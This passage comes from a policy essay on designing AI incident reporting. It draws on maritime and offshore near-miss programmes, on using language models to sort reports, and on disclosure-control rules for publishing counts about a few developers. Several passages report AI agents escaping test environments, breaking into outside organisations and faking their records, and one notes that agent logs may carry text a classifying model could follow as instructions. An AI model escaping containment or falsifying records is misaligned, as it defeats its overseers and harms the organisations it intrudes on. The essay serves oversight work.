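The draft counts near misses as incidents, but its largest group of fields describes harm, and many of those would be empty for a near miss. It also does not specify who must report, when or to whom. CSET has also proposed a standard set of components, drawing on reporting in transport, health care and cybersecurity.

The most durable fields would probably record facts that two people reading the same logs could agree on. These might include the exact model version, the tools it could use, the control it got past, what it reached, and who or what detected the failure. The cause would have a separate field that the developer could leave open, similar to the "assessment pending" option in offshore reporting.

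The revised incident form from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, similarly uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can spot attacks on different organisations that may be connected. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), the agency expects a report to take about 30 minutes, so using consistent terms need not make a form long.

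*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) proposes adverse-event reporting for AI, like that long used in health care and transport. It argues that many risks of frontier models depend on context and may appear only after release, so testing beforehand can't catch them all. Developers and the businesses and people who use their models would send structured reports, and governments would adapt their policies as new risks emerged. The system would have to handle large numbers of reports efficiently, which favours fixed fields. But nobody can design a field for a risk that nobody has foreseen, so reporters also need space to describe an event in their own words.

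Reporters can leave important information out of a written account. In BTS's near-miss programme for shipping, only 14 per cent of companies' records included an answer to the question of what might have happened if nobody had stopped the event, according to the *SafeMTS Report* (2025). An AI form could make this question mandatory, since the answer is the main reason to study a near miss.

### New categories for old reports

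When categories have to change, the steward can number each version and re-sort old reports under the new one. Otherwise the change can look like a trend. BTS moved many maritime reports from "inspection" to "rounds", the crew's regular checks around the ship. Someone who compared the old and new totals without knowing this might conclude that inspections had become safer and rounds more dangerous.

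AI categories might need to change every year, and reclassifying old reports takes a lot of time. A maritime specialist could review an average report, with its 24 fields, in about 20 minutes. At that speed, the programme's 19,161 reports would take one person almost 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

A steward could instead recode a random sample of old reports. If 30 of 100 sampled reports under "escaped test environment" belonged in a new category, about 30 per cent of all the old reports under that heading probably did too. The steward could then publish totals under both the old and new categories for a year, so that readers could see how much of any change came from the new categories. Only the steward could do the recoding, because outsiders would never see the reports.

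Some old reports can't be recoded. For example, a new category may depend on whether the agent recognised that it was in a test. If nobody recorded this at the time, the correct entry is "unknown".

### Sorting reports with a language model

BTS's maritime study tested whether language models could do most of this work. Eight companies had supplied reports of near misses and hazards from 2020 to 2024, in files with 16 to 55 fields. BTS matched up the fields, removed duplicates and had specialists label 200 randomly chosen reports by hand. It then compared the models' labels with the specialists' labels. All the models ran inside BTS's own protected systems, so the reports never left those systems.

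BTS first gave Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, a description of each event and a list of 23 possible causes. The model matched at least one of the specialists' causes in only 46 to 53 per cent of reports. After BTS merged the causes into 11 groups, the model reached 48 per cent with one example of a correctly labelled report and 69 per cent with eight. Maverick, a Meta model more than 100 times as large, reached 88 per cent. In tests that involved selected high-potential near misses, it did best, at 83 to 94 per cent, when it also received the report's title and short description.

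These percentages overstate the models' accuracy, because a report counted as a match if the model got just one cause right. In a sample report from the programme, somebody moving a chair on the bridge bumped a switch and closed three watertight doors, which cut two electrical cables. The listed causes were carelessness, poor communication, bad design, poor planning and failure to follow procedure. A model that returned only "carelessness" would have counted as a match, even though the crew's first remedy was to put a cover over the switch.

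BTS also made the task easier by merging carelessness, complacency, distraction and fatigue into a single cause, "mental lapse". BTS says grouping causes improved performance by 0 to 15 per cent, depending on the analysis. But the merger removed a distinction that a safety manager could have used, since a tired sailor needs rest and a careless one may need training.

Specialists identified causes for about 2 per cent of reports in the earlier pilot, whereas the model found at least one cause for nearly every report. It assigned 30,593 causes to 19,159 events, or about 1.6 each, although the report gives the average as 1.2. Other fields stayed mostly empty. The model could fill in a potential consequence for only 3,536 events, fewer than one in five, and it marked many of those "not applicable". It could not identify the vessel type in any of one company's reports. BTS attributes such gaps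 to descriptions with too little detail and still wants specialists to check the results. It estimates that they could review six reports an hour, twice as many as before, if a model prepared the reports first.

An AI steward would face extra problems. If it used a Meta model, rivals might suspect that the model classified Meta's failures more leniently, even if the model ran on the steward's own computers. An agent's logs might also contain text that the model reading them could follow as an instruction. And if the steward switched to a newer model, the totals could change even though the failures hadn't. The steward could check for this by running both models on the same reports, already labelled by specialists.

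A language model is also likely to put a new kind of failure into an old category if the prompt doesn't include a better one. In the maritime data, "other" became the largest category of shipboard activity, at 19 per cent, after BTS merged some of the more specific ones. An AI steward's specialists should first read the reports under "other" and a random sample from the named categories, because the model may have put a new kind of failure in either place.

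## Whether totals can hide a few developers and still teach anything

After sorting its reports, a steward has to decide which counts are safe to publish. Even without names attached, a total that only a few companies contributed to may let them work out each other's figures. Statisticians call the methods for preventing this "disclosure control." The standard American manual was the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), which the committee has since reworked as its Data Protection Toolkit.

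### Small counts and subtraction

The simplest method is to set a minimum number of contributors. If a total comes from two developers, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's, so statistical agencies often require at least three. The US agricultural statistics service, for example, withholds many figures that come from fewer than three farms.

Ritchie (2021), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, calls the minimum number of observations "the crucial statistic" when checking a table. But the effect of a minimum depends on whether it counts events or developers. Fifty events from one developer would pass a minimum of ten. If the minimum applied to developers, a steward with only four could publish nothing.

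A steward can leave out an unsafe figure, but readers may be able to recover it by subtraction. Suppose four AI developers report 50 events in a year. The AI figures here and in the examples below are invented.

| | During testing | After release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent entered a system without permission | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Agent faked its records | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| Total | 34 | 16 | 50 |

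One developer reported all seven cases of faked records after release, so the steward removes the 7. Anyone can recover it by subtracting 14 from 21, or 9 from 16. Removing the 14 and the 9 as well isn't enough, because readers can subtract 20 from 29 to get the 9, then subtract that from 16 to get the 7. The steward has to remove all four figures inside the table and keep only the totals. Readers would still learn that agents had faked records 21 times, but not whether this happened mostly in testing.

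Statisticians call these extra removals complementary suppression. In a bigger table, removing four well-chosen figures could be enough, and the rest could stay.

### A large developer among small ones

Even a total with enough contributors can reveal roughly how many events the largest one reported. Suppose developers A, B, C and D reported 40, 6, 3 and 1 events, for a total of 50. B can subtract its own 6 and learn that the other three reported 44 between them. If B guesses that A reported all 44, it will be only 10 per cent too high.

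| Who estimates A's count | Subtracts | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 44 | 10% |
| C | 3 | 47 | 17.5% |
| D | 1 | 49 | 22.5% |
| An outsider | Nothing | 50 | 25% |

B gets closest because it has the most to subtract. The p-percent rule is a test of how close the second-largest contributor can get. If T is the total, and x1 and x2 are the two largest contributions, T is unsafe when:

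T − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1

The left side is the amount by which the second-largest contributor would overestimate the largest contributor's figure. Here it is 50 − 40 − 6 = 4. If the steward sets p at 15, the total is unsafe, because 4 is less than 6 (15 per cent of 40). If it sets p at 10, the total just passes, because 4 is not less than 4 (10 per cent of 40).

Statisticians advise agencies to keep p secret. If outsiders knew its value, they could infer roughly how far one developer dominated a total from the fact that it was withheld.

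The rule assumes that B knows nothing about C and D in advance. *Practical Considerations in Applying the pq-Rule for Primary Disclosure Suppressions* (O'Malley and Ernst, 2007) discusses a more general version that allows for what rivals already know. Suppose B can estimate the combined figure for C and D to within 50 per cent, so it knows they had between 2 and 6 events. B can then place A's figure between 38 and 42, within 5 per cent of the truth. The total that passed at p = 10 would now fail. AI developers read each other's publications and hire each other's staff, so they probably have some idea of how their rivals are doing.

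B and C could also compare figures, subtract 9, and conclude that A had at most 41. The largest developers already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, so a steward should consider the risk of such comparisons when it chooses a rule.

### When a developer publishes its own count

The steward can't control what developers say about themselves. Suppose it sets p at 10 and publishes the total of 50. A, hoping to get credit for openness, then announces that it reported 40 events. Anyone can then work out that the other three reported 10 between them.

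| Who calculates | What it can now work out |
|---|---|
| B | C and D had 4 between them |
| C | B and D had 7 between them, so B had at most 7 |
| D | B and C had 9 between them, so B had at most 9 |

Before A's announcement, C knew only that its three rivals had 47 events between them. Now C can tell that B had at most 7, and the true figure is 6. A's announcement has therefore removed much of B's secrecy. If B then publishes its figure too, C and D can work out each other's exactly.

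The steward can't take back a published total, but it could ask developers beforehand whether they plan to publish their own counts. If A does, the steward no longer has to protect A's figure and can run the test on the other 10 events. At p = 15 they pass, because 10 − 6 − 3 leaves 1, which is slightly more than 15 per cent of B's 6. A's openness would then let the steward publish a total it would otherwise have withheld. At p = 20 the remaining events would fail.

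This could easily happen. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 escapes by November 2026. A rival that subtracted such a number from a steward's total might still get the wrong answer, because the company and the steward might count incidents differently.

### How many companies there are to hide among

Offshore oil has more companies than frontier AI, though not enormously more. In 2017, 18 of the 28 active operators reported failures of well control equipment, and four of them filed 81.8 per cent of the reports.

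That lopsided total still passes the p-percent rule at p = 15. The other 14 operators filed 18.2 per cent of the reports. Even if one of the top four had filed almost the whole 81.8 per cent, 15 per cent of its share would be only about 12.3 per cent of the total, so the 14 smaller contributors' reports would be enough to hide its figure. By 2023 only nine operators were reporting, which left BTS fewer companies to combine in a total.

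California's SB 53 covers an even smaller group. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance services, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta "and a handful of others". This is a loose count from a vendor's blog, but it suggests about five to ten developers. The number could also change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

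With so few companies, even the number that reported an event can reveal which ones did. When BTS says that 18 of 28 operators reported a failure, readers can't tell which 18 they were. But if a steward said that all five of its developers had reported a loss of control, readers would know that each of them had.

### Recognising a company from its story

A steward may also want to publish what happened, but the details could reveal which developer was involved. BTS's reviewers look for combinations of details that could identify an offshore company. In AI, outsiders often have plenty of material to compare with an anonymous account. Developers publish system cards describing how they tested a new model and how it behaved, and journalists have covered the 2026 incidents closely.

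If a steward reported that one developer's models had escaped from their test environments and broken into three outside organisations, readers could identify the developer as Anthropic, which disclosed this in July, according to Engadget. Even if the steward left out the number of organisations, readers might still identify Anthropic from the date or the kind of test.

An anonymous account may also become identifiable after it is published, so a steward can't judge whether it is safe solely from what is public that day. In a comment on CircleID, Justin Philip Flores describes how a cloud firewall caught an escape by Alibaba's ROME agent. The team training the agent first assumed this was an ordinary security incident, and traced the activity to the agent only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with the training records. According to Flores, the developers included this as an anecdote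 in a much longer technical paper, and the press didn't pick it up for months. If a steward had published an anonymous account of the case before the paper came out, nobody could have matched the two at the time, but anyone who later read both would probably have recognised it.

Matching an anonymous account to a publicly known incident does little harm if the company has already described the incident in full. The danger is greater when the account adds something. For example, a developer may have announced a break-in without mentioning that its staff had dismissed two earlier warnings. If the steward's account includes the warnings, a reader who recognises the break-in learns about them too. A plaintiff's lawyer would have good reason to look for such matches.

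### What an engineer can do with a good finding

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) has found ways to publish useful detail about offshore operations without naming companies. Its *Special Report* (2025) covers a type of safety valve that sits in the pipe that carries oil up a well. Hydraulic fluid from the platform pushes a piston that holds the valve open, and a spring closes it if the pressure drops. In 2022, well fluids leaked from two of these valves into the sea. BTS wrote the report because the regulator and the valves' manufacturers had asked for information.

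BTS had 354 failures from 2017 to 2024 to study, some reported to SafeOCS and others that BTS found in BSEE's records. It sorted 36 valve models from five manufacturers into six design groups and published its results by group, so readers can't tell which model failed.

One group uses compressed nitrogen to help the piston work at great depth. BTS analysed 43 failures in this group, 39 of them in wells with wellheads on the seabed. If the seals around the piston fail, oil from the well can get into the hydraulic line. On a platform, it ends up in the hydraulic fluid tank. At many seabed wells, the line releases used fluid into the water, so the oil can escape with it. This is how oil reached the sea in the two most serious cases in the data.

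An engineer in charge of a seabed well could use the report in several ways:

- Check whether the well has a nitrogen-charged valve, and ask the manufacturer whether it has the older seals.
- Watch the hydraulic line for unexpected pressure. BTS lists 15 cases of this and says they could have led to oil leaks.
- If one of the valve's two hydraulic lines leaks, shut it off and use the other. This stopped further leakage in four cases.
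- Keep the hydraulic pressure high enough to hold the valve fully open. One manufacturer told BTS that the seals can otherwise vibrate and wear out early.
- Consider a different design for the next well. One group uses magnets to move the valve, which keeps the piston seals away from the oil. The Gulf has about 50 of these.

The report has weaknesses. Operators gave no known root cause for about a third of the failures, because they usually try to fix a valve in place. Removing one requires a rig and can cost more than the well is worth. The number of nitrogen-charged valves is also uncertain. BTS estimates from BSEE's data that companies have installed at least 850, while manufacturers' sales figures suggest about 1,500. The 43 failures would be about five per 100 valves on the first estimate and three on the second.

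BTS also took some risks with confidentiality. Several tables contain counts of 1 or 2, so it evidently didn't apply a minimum of three to the number of failed valves. These counts are fairly harmless if readers don't know who owns the valve. But the report mentions a valve that failed three times, about six months apart, in a well completed in 1994 and abandoned in 2022. BSEE publishes records of individual wells, so someone might be able to identify the well. However, BTS took some of its cases from BSEE's own files, so this detail may not have come from a confidential report.

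If an AI steward announced that developers had reported 50 events in which an agent got past a control, an engineer at one developer would learn that other companies have this problem, but not which control to check.

The steward could do better by copying BTS's design groups. It might sort test environments by whether the testing software, the host computer or a physical gap blocks internet access. It could then report, for example, that 11 of 14 escapes happened where only the testing software blocked access, most of them soon after a restart. An engineer could check for that weakness the same day without knowing whose agents had escaped.

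Each of BTS's three main groups includes models from several manufacturers. If every AI developer builds its own test environment, some groups might contain only one company. The steward would then have to use broader groups, which could make the advice less specific, or publish the advice without numbers.

### Other ways to publish

A steward could wait a year or two before releasing details. This would give the developer time to fix the fault, and the account would be less useful to attackers. But the delay wouldn't make the developer harder to recognise, and a victim might still have time to sue. Other developers would eventually get the full lesson, although some of it might concern models no longer in use.

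Pooling several years makes it harder to work out each company's figures if the company with the most events changes from year to year. Suppose that in the second year A reports 5 events, B 30, C 8 and D 7, bringing the two-year figures to 45 for A, 36 for B, 11 for C and 8 for D, a total of 100. C and D together account for 19, far more than 15 per cent of A's 45, so the steward can safely publish the two-year total. B's best estimate of A's figure, found by subtracting its own 36 from the total, would be 64, or 42 per cent too high.

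The steward can't also publish the second year's total of 50, even though it would pass the test by itself, because anyone could subtract it from 100 and recover the unsafe total for the first year. Pooling therefore hides whether the problem is getting better or worse. It also doesn't help if the same developer dominates every year. If the second year repeated the first, the two-year figures would be 80, 12, 6 and 2, and the total would still fail at p = 15.

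Pooling several years of reports lets a steward study failures too rare to show a pattern in one year. BTS combined eight years of data on valves, but an eight-year total for AI would mix failures from models that have little in common.

With the developer's consent, a steward could also publish edited accounts of single events, as NASA does in aviation. These could teach engineers more than any total because they can explain how one mistake led to another. But there are perhaps only five to ten frontier developers, far fewer than there are pilots, so editing would conceal a developer's identity only if several of them could plausibly have had the same failure. Developers might also refuse consent for their most embarrassing cases, so the published accounts would make the industry look more careful than it is.

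In his CircleID essay, Gabriel Accascina argues that any exceptions to publishing lessons should be "narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited". He adds that people can build AI systems wherever they have models and computing power, so lessons that stay among a few large companies won't reach everyone who needs them. A steward bound by CIPSEA couldn't override a developer's refusal as Accascina might want, but it could write general advice based on several cases.

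Another option is to give vetted analysts access to the full reports, as the Bureau of Transportation Statistics already does. It says its outside experts on drilling and equipment review the reports and help interpret them, but don't examine the failed parts or interview the people involved. Analysts at an AI steward could learn much more than the public, including whether two developers had made the same mistake. Developers would have to trust the analysts, and anything the analysts published would still need checking.

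That check could rely on judgment instead of a fixed numerical limit. Ritchie distinguishes systems that enforce a strict minimum count from those that rely more on principles and give the minimum less weight. Under the second approach, trained staff could approve a count of two if nobody could realistically trace it, and reject a count of 20 if one company obviously dominated it. The British Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) also allows different solutions for different datasets. This flexibility would suit AI, because a rule designed for thousands of farms might leave a steward with almost nothing to publish about a few AI developers.

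Valve manufacturers can ask BTS for data tailored to a particular product improvement. To answer one question about a feature that equalises pressure across the valve, BTS says it would need serial numbers from the manufacturer and the operator's permission to share the failure data. An AI steward could do the same for a company that makes testing software. The company would learn how its own product had failed, while the public would see only data in broad groups.

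Reports that name the developer protect it least but can teach the public most. Outsiders can compare the company's account with their own logs and ask about anything it left out. Other developers can check whether they use the same software or training methods. Naming makes most sense after a harmful incident that victims or journalists have already traced to a company, because a steward would gain little by hiding the name. If nobody outside the company knows about a near miss, the prospect of being named could stop the developer from reporting it.

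BSEE issued a public warning, Safety Alert 419, alongside the confidential data on valves to help operators detect failed piston seals before oil leaked into the sea. Operators could act on the alert without waiting for the special report, which gave more information about how common the failures were and which designs were at risk.

### California's first report

California's Office of Emergency Services will face the same problem in its first aggregate report, due on 1 January 2027. The statute, as given by CounselStack, requires the report to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It doesn't set a minimum number of contributors or require a test like the p-percent rule.

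The first report may cover too few incidents for these tests to matter, since state officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold. If the office reviewed no incidents, it would have nobody to protect. But a total of zero would look strange after a year in which the governor's own announcement referred to "dozens of recent incidents", according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

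A total of one would be harder to handle because it would describe a single incident. If the office named the type of incident, readers would probably try to match it with cases they already knew about. With two incidents from two developers, each developer would know that the other had reported one.

Readers also need to know what the office counted. It must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, and it counts only incidents it has reviewed. A zero could mean that developers sent nothing, or that the office received reports and decided none met the threshold. The office could publish the number of reports received separately from the number that qualified. If it withholds a figure to protect a company, it should say so, because readers might otherwise mistake a blank for a zero.

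Later reports may cover more incidents. In November, an expert panel convened by the governor recommended wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If lawmakers agree, the state could receive many more reports, though from about the same number of developers. The office might then have enough cases to find useful patterns, but one large developer could still account for most of the total.

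New York's annual reports will give readers another chance to identify a developer by subtracting one total from another. The state's law is now close to California's, so the two states may count many of the same incidents. If California reported 11 incidents and New York 12, the difference might point to a developer that only New York's law covers, although it could also result from different dates or deadlines. The two offices could reduce the risk of exposing a developer by agreeing on categories and reporting periods, and by checking their figures together before either publishes.
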